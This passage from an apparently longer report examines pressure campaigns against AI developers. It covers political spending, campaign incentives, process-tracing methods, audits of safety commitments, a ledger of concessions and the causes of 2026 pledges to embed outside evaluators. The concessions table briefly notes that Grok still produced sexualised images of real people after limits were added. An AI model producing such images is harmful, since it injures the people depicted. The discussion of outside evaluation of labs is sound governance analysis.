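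The timing of a company's grant or commission is weak evidence that it was a response to critics. OpenAI, for example, announced its commission before the petition. Still, McDonnell and King studied 221 boycotts and found that companies generally publicised more good works once a boycott began, which is a reason to check whether a new grant or commission addresses the original complaint.

In a 2015 study of 300 large firms from 1993 to 2009, McDonnell, King and Sarah Soule found that firms that activists repeatedly targeted adopted defensive measures, such as reports on their social conduct, and that these measures made the firms more receptive to later campaigns. They argued that such measures give outside monitors more power, even if the firm only wanted to protect its image. Campaigners now use AI developers' safety frameworks in a similar way, to point out when a developer has broken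 its word.

### Political spending

People in the AI industry have also spent heavily against politicians who want to regulate it. Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who had written AI legislation, ran for Congress in a Democratic primary on 23 June 2026. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that a group called Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against him through a subsidiary by the week before the vote. The group's donors included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

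Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. Bores warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI. It could have that effect even if he won, because few candidates for a state legislature can expect anyone to spend millions defending them.

The AI industry was not united against Bores. Groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million supporting him, and Chris Larsen, an investor in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million. Together, these sums were nearly twice what Leading the Future had spent. But a politician who needs one AI company's money to survive an attack by another's backers may find it harder to criticise either company.

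### When campaigners punish progress

Companies shape their critics' incentives by deciding whom to fund and whom to subpoena, and critics also shape the companies' incentives. In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, Johnston warned that campaigners can easily push a company to improve its image without improving its conduct.

Johnston's example was a campaign against responsible scaling policies, the kind of safety framework that Anthropic introduced in 2023. The campaign ran advertisements quoting AI leaders who had admitted that the technology could go catastrophically wrong. Johnston thought these admissions were useful because they encouraged the public and legislators to take the danger seriously. If campaigners used them to attack the companies, executives might stop making them, and only the companies that spoke openly would face scrutiny. A company might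 likewise decide not to publish an imperfect safety policy if publishing it brought more criticism than having none.

Suppose an invented developer, Hazel, loses $5 million a year to criticism for having no safety framework, and publishing a modest one would cost it $3 million. If campaigners attack the framework's gaps and the criticism then costs Hazel $6 million, it loses $9 million in total and would have done better to publish nothing. If they welcome the framework and the criticism then costs $1 million, Hazel loses only $4 million, so publishing is worthwhile.

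Johnston proposed "a careful balance of carrots and sticks". When the restaurant chain Popeyes promised better treatment of chickens, Mercy For Animals publicly commended it. Johnston doubted that anyone at Mercy For Animals thought Popeyes had solved the problem. By praising Popeyes, the group showed the chain and its competitors that campaigners would reward a company for moving ahead of its rivals and pressure those that stayed behind.

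Some readers disagreed. One replied that the public has a right to know when people building AI think it might kill everyone, and would reasonably ask why they are building it. Another wanted different organisations to offer more praise and more pressure at the same time. This reader thought there was almost no risk that AI leaders would go quiet, because others would then take over the public debate. Events since then mostly support that prediction. In September 2026 the heads of four leading developers publicly backed slower development, after critics had spent years quoting their warnings back at them.

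California's use of OpenAI's own safety reports against the company suggests that Johnston's worry about imperfect policies and disclosures has held up better. He also had a good answer to the reader who cited the radical flank effect. He argued that militant groups may help moderates by making extreme demands about an issue, but that attacking a modest reform is different. In his experience of cage-free campaigning, activists who called the reform a scam only strengthened the myth that it was meaningless. The reader changed his mind and withdrew the comment.

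Too much praise is also a risk, because Hazel may stop at the modest framework if nobody asks for more. Johnston wanted only for campaigners to stop attacking the improvements themselves, not for every group to offer rewards. Not For Private Gain did something close to this after OpenAI's settlement in October 2025, when it welcomed the improvements and then named what it would be watching.

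## How much the campaigns won and how much they caused

Campaigners often claim credit when a company makes a concession, but whether the company changed and whether the campaign caused the change are separate questions. Google did change, publishing a safety report when it launched Gemini 3 Pro, but PauseAI's protests may have had little to do with it. OpenAI clearly brought back GPT-4o because of pressure from its users, but it withdrew the model again six months later.

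Outsiders can often see whether a company changed what it does. It is harder to tell whether a campaign caused the change, because nobody can observe what the company would have done without the campaign.

### How to tell whether a campaign caused a change

Several kinds of evidence help:

- **Timing.** A cause has to come before its effect. Amazon launched its Climate Pledge after its employees had announced a walkout but a day before they held it. The threat could have influenced the company, but the walkout itself could not.
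- **The company's explanation.** Companies prefer reasons that flatter them, so an explanation is more believable when it is embarrassing. Altman's admission that OpenAI's first Pentagon announcement looked sloppy is a good example.
- **Internal documents.** Messages written while managers were deciding are better evidence than statements they made afterwards. The public usually sees them only after a leak or a lawsuit.
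- **Rivals that faced no campaign.** If they made the same change, something else probably caused it. OpenAI's rivals took a year to copy its whistleblowing policy, which suggests that OpenAI's own scandal mattered. This comparison can mislead, though, because a rival may change to avoid becoming the next target.
- **Other causes.** A new law, a lawsuit or a competitor's decision may explain the change just as well.

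Political scientists combine such evidence through *process tracing*, which means breaking a causal story into steps and looking for evidence of each one. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes several tests. A true story must pass a *hoop test*, so failing it rules the story out, but passing it proves little. A *smoking gun* is evidence that would be very hard to explain if the story were false. Finding one nearly proves the story, but a true story can easily lack one.

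One example is the claim that *The Guardian*'s report on Unit 8200 made Microsoft cut off some of the Israeli defence ministry's services. This claim passes a hoop test only if Microsoft had not decided to do so before the report appeared on 6 August 2025. As far as outsiders can tell, it passes, because Microsoft's review in May had found no breach and the company hired a new law firm nine days after the report. An internal order to cut off the services because of the newspaper's evidence would be a smoking gun. Brad Smith's message to staff comes close, since he told them that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not see.

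Later researchers have turned these tests into probabilities, according to a 2019 addendum to Collier's article. As an invented example, suppose someone initially gives a story a 50 per cent chance of being true.

| Test | Chance of seeing the evidence if the story is true | Chance if it is false | Chance the story is true, if the evidence appears | Chance the story is true, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
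| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

For example, the chance after passing the hoop test is

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 66 per cent.

The best evidence would confirm one explanation and rule out all the others, but such evidence is rarely available, according to BetterEvaluation, a resource for people who evaluate public programmes. Two explanations can also both be true, and *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) points out that when causes work independently, confirming one does not test the other. Smith's message is evidence that the newspaper influenced Microsoft, but it doesn't show that the employees had no influence.

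### Do AI companies keep their promises?

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangers and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions about what each company had done. A company got a point for each "yes" supported by its own public documents up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company, agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

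The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13. Companies did worst on protecting *model weights*, the files needed to copy a trained model. The average for that was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. A company that guarded its models well but disclosed nothing would score zero, even though it might have a decent security reason for its silence. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with Thorn, a child-safety group, although the researchers noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

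The scores also don't show that the commitments changed anything. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but Wang and colleagues observed that the market already rewards this. They recommended that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they had done, partly to show whether they would have done it without the commitment.

Other audits cover the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise by February 2025. xAI published its final framework six months later, so a company's record depends on when someone checks it.

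Many frameworks are also too vague to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria and found it difficult to tell from such documents whether a company had kept its commitments. A company that copied the best practice from each of its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18.

The most recent large audit is the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, in which seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades cover safety practices in general, so a low one doesn't mean a company broke a promise. But the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own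 if their models became too dangerous.

The institute's reviewers included the president of Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed. OpenAI still came second, and the institute averaged the seven reviewers' scores, so one hostile reviewer could not have changed the result much.

### A ledger of concessions

The table covers nine concessions since 2024. The "Step" column uses the four-step scale, where 1 is a public statement, 2 is a written policy, 3 is a practice that outsiders can check and 4 is a legally enforceable duty. The last column gives a judgement of how likely it is that outside critics, including users, litigants and the press, made a substantial difference.

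| Concession | Main ask | What the company granted | Step | Fulfilment by December 2026 | Confidence in attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Let leavers keep their shares and speak freely | Both, for most former staff | 4 | No known breach | High: it gave way six days after exposure |
| OpenAI's MOU, 2025 | Keep the nonprofit in control and put the mission first | Nonprofit appoints directors; mission comes first on safety only | 4 | Critics say it meets the minimum but not the intent | Medium: officials acted first, but the terms got stricter |
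| Gemini's safety report, 2025 | Publish test results on a timetable | No timetable, but a report at Gemini 3 Pro's launch | 3 | Done for that model | Low: new rules explain it as well |
| Microsoft's service cut-off, 2025 | End all work for the Israeli military | An end to some storage and AI services | 3 | Done, but some defence work moved to rivals | High for the press, medium for staff: only the press had proof |
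| OpenAI's Pentagon wording, 2026 | Refuse mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | A stricter surveillance clause; no change on weapons | 4, if OpenAI enforces it | Outsiders cannot check | High: it rewrote terms it had just defended |
| GPT-4o's return, 2025 | Restore the model | Access for paying users | 3 | Ended after six months | High: it reversed within a day |
| Grok's limits, 2026 | Remove X and Grok from app stores until X fixes the problem | No removal, but limits on editing photographs of real people | 3 | Partial: reporters still got sexualised images | Low for advocacy groups: regulators and Apple were already acting |
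| Character.AI's age ban, 2025 | Compensate families and protect children | No open-ended chat for under-18s | 3 | No known reversal; a new owner could end it | Fairly high: lawsuits came first, though a legal ban was possible |
| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | Give outsiders lasting access inside the company | Pledges, then teams at Anthropic and OpenAI | 1, then 3 | Mostly kept at Anthropic, partly at OpenAI | Low for organised campaigns: an accident and rivalry explain more |

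Only the first concession has both given critics nearly everything they wanted and lasted. GPT-4o's defenders also got most of what they wanted, but only for a while.

A campaign's influence is clearest when a company quickly reversed a decision, because other causes had little time to intervene. Changes made that quickly tend to be small and simple. The MOU may be the most important concession in the table, but it took more than a year, during which OpenAI also had to deal with Musk, its investors and two attorneys general. That makes it hard to establish how much of the credit belongs to the campaigners.

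### Campaigns that won nothing

A list of concessions leaves out campaigns that won none. These include the protests against Project Nimbus, the second attempt to save GPT-4o, QuitGPT's demand about political donations, the calls for a conditional pause, and the 2026 shareholder proposals on AI.

All nine campaigns in the ledger won something, a success rate of 100 per cent. Adding these five failures lowers the rate to 9 in 14, or 64 per cent. Counting ten shareholder proposals separately, rather than as one failure, lowers it to 9 in 23, or 39 per cent. Only two campaigns got most of what they asked for, which is 14 per cent of the 14 or 9 per cent of the 23. Nobody has a complete list of campaigns, so none of these is the true rate, but the first is certainly too high.

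Leaving out failures can also give credit to the wrong tactic. The campaign that won at Microsoft included occupying an executive's office, but Google's employees also held a sit-in and lost, so the Microsoft case alone doesn't show that sit-ins work.

### What caused the evaluator pledges?

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. The attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation, competition between the labs and the prospect of new laws could each have contributed to these promises. A good explanation has to account for both their content and their timing.

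The idea of outside assessment predated that week's events and had developed mostly through cooperative work rather than campaigning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which had contributors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, proposed rigorous outside assessment in January. In a pilot that began in February, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic therefore already had a suitable partner and some experience of giving it access, which made the pledge a smaller step.

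The Hugging Face attack happened in July, early enough to have prompted the pledge. It also explains the pledge's content, because evaluators who see only finished models could not have caught the attack. Amodei cited it as a reason to slow down. Blaming a competitor's accident was convenient for him, but he added that similar, less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic. The two-month delay does little to weaken this explanation, because METR did not publish its investigation until 26 August.

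In October Anthropic said it was in early discussions with Hugging Face itself about evaluation work. This is further evidence of the kind Collier calls a "straw in the wind", which shifts the odds only slightly.

Coxon resigned four days before the pledge, so his warning explains the pledge's timing better than the attack does. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger agreed with him and added that Anthropic had no plan yet. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes a media storm around the company that week. A three-step plan from the chief executive was an obvious way to respond.

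But Coxon's known posts did not ask for embedded evaluators, and Amodei may already have been writing his essay. No draft from before 8 September is public. If one contained the pledge, Coxon could have affected little more than the publication date, while a draft without it would make his resignation look much more important.

Competition explains Altman's pledge much better than Amodei's. The AI Evaluator Forum linked to the executives' posts on X, whose ID numbers encode the time of posting. The ID numbers show that Musk posted about an hour after Amodei, and Altman about two and a half hours after Amodei. Altman could hardly have designed an evaluation programme in that time, but he could easily have decided not to look less careful than Anthropic. Mowshowitz also treats Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's. The narrower access that OpenAI gave evaluators in November fits this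 explanation.

Coxon had accused OpenAI and Anthropic, but the heads of SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also backed embedded evaluators. They must have had some reason besides answering his accusation, such as competition or fear of regulation.

Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, so a company might have offered access voluntarily to avoid stricter rules. That motive fits Anthropic poorly, because Amodei asked governments to make other developers match his pledge. It fits OpenAI somewhat better, though OpenAI endorsed parts of the act three days later.

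The White House accord provides another test. On 29 September six companies signed this voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord would have given a company that made its pledge mainly to avoid regulation less reason to keep it. OpenAI fell short of its pledge, but Anthropic gave METR's team access about two weeks after the accord.

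The attack is therefore the best explanation for what Anthropic promised, and Coxon probably led the company to promise it sooner. Altman seems mainly to have been matching a competitor when refusing would have looked especially bad to the public and Congress.

Organised campaigns played a smaller part. Amodei used the July petition's phrase, "pacing the frontier", and linked to its website, so its signatories probably influenced how he presented his plan. But they had not asked companies to admit evaluators, and the AI Evaluator Forum asked for this only after the pledges. Anthropic might well have made a similar promise within a few months even if Coxon had stayed quiet, but OpenAI seems much less likely to have let outsiders in at all without the attack.
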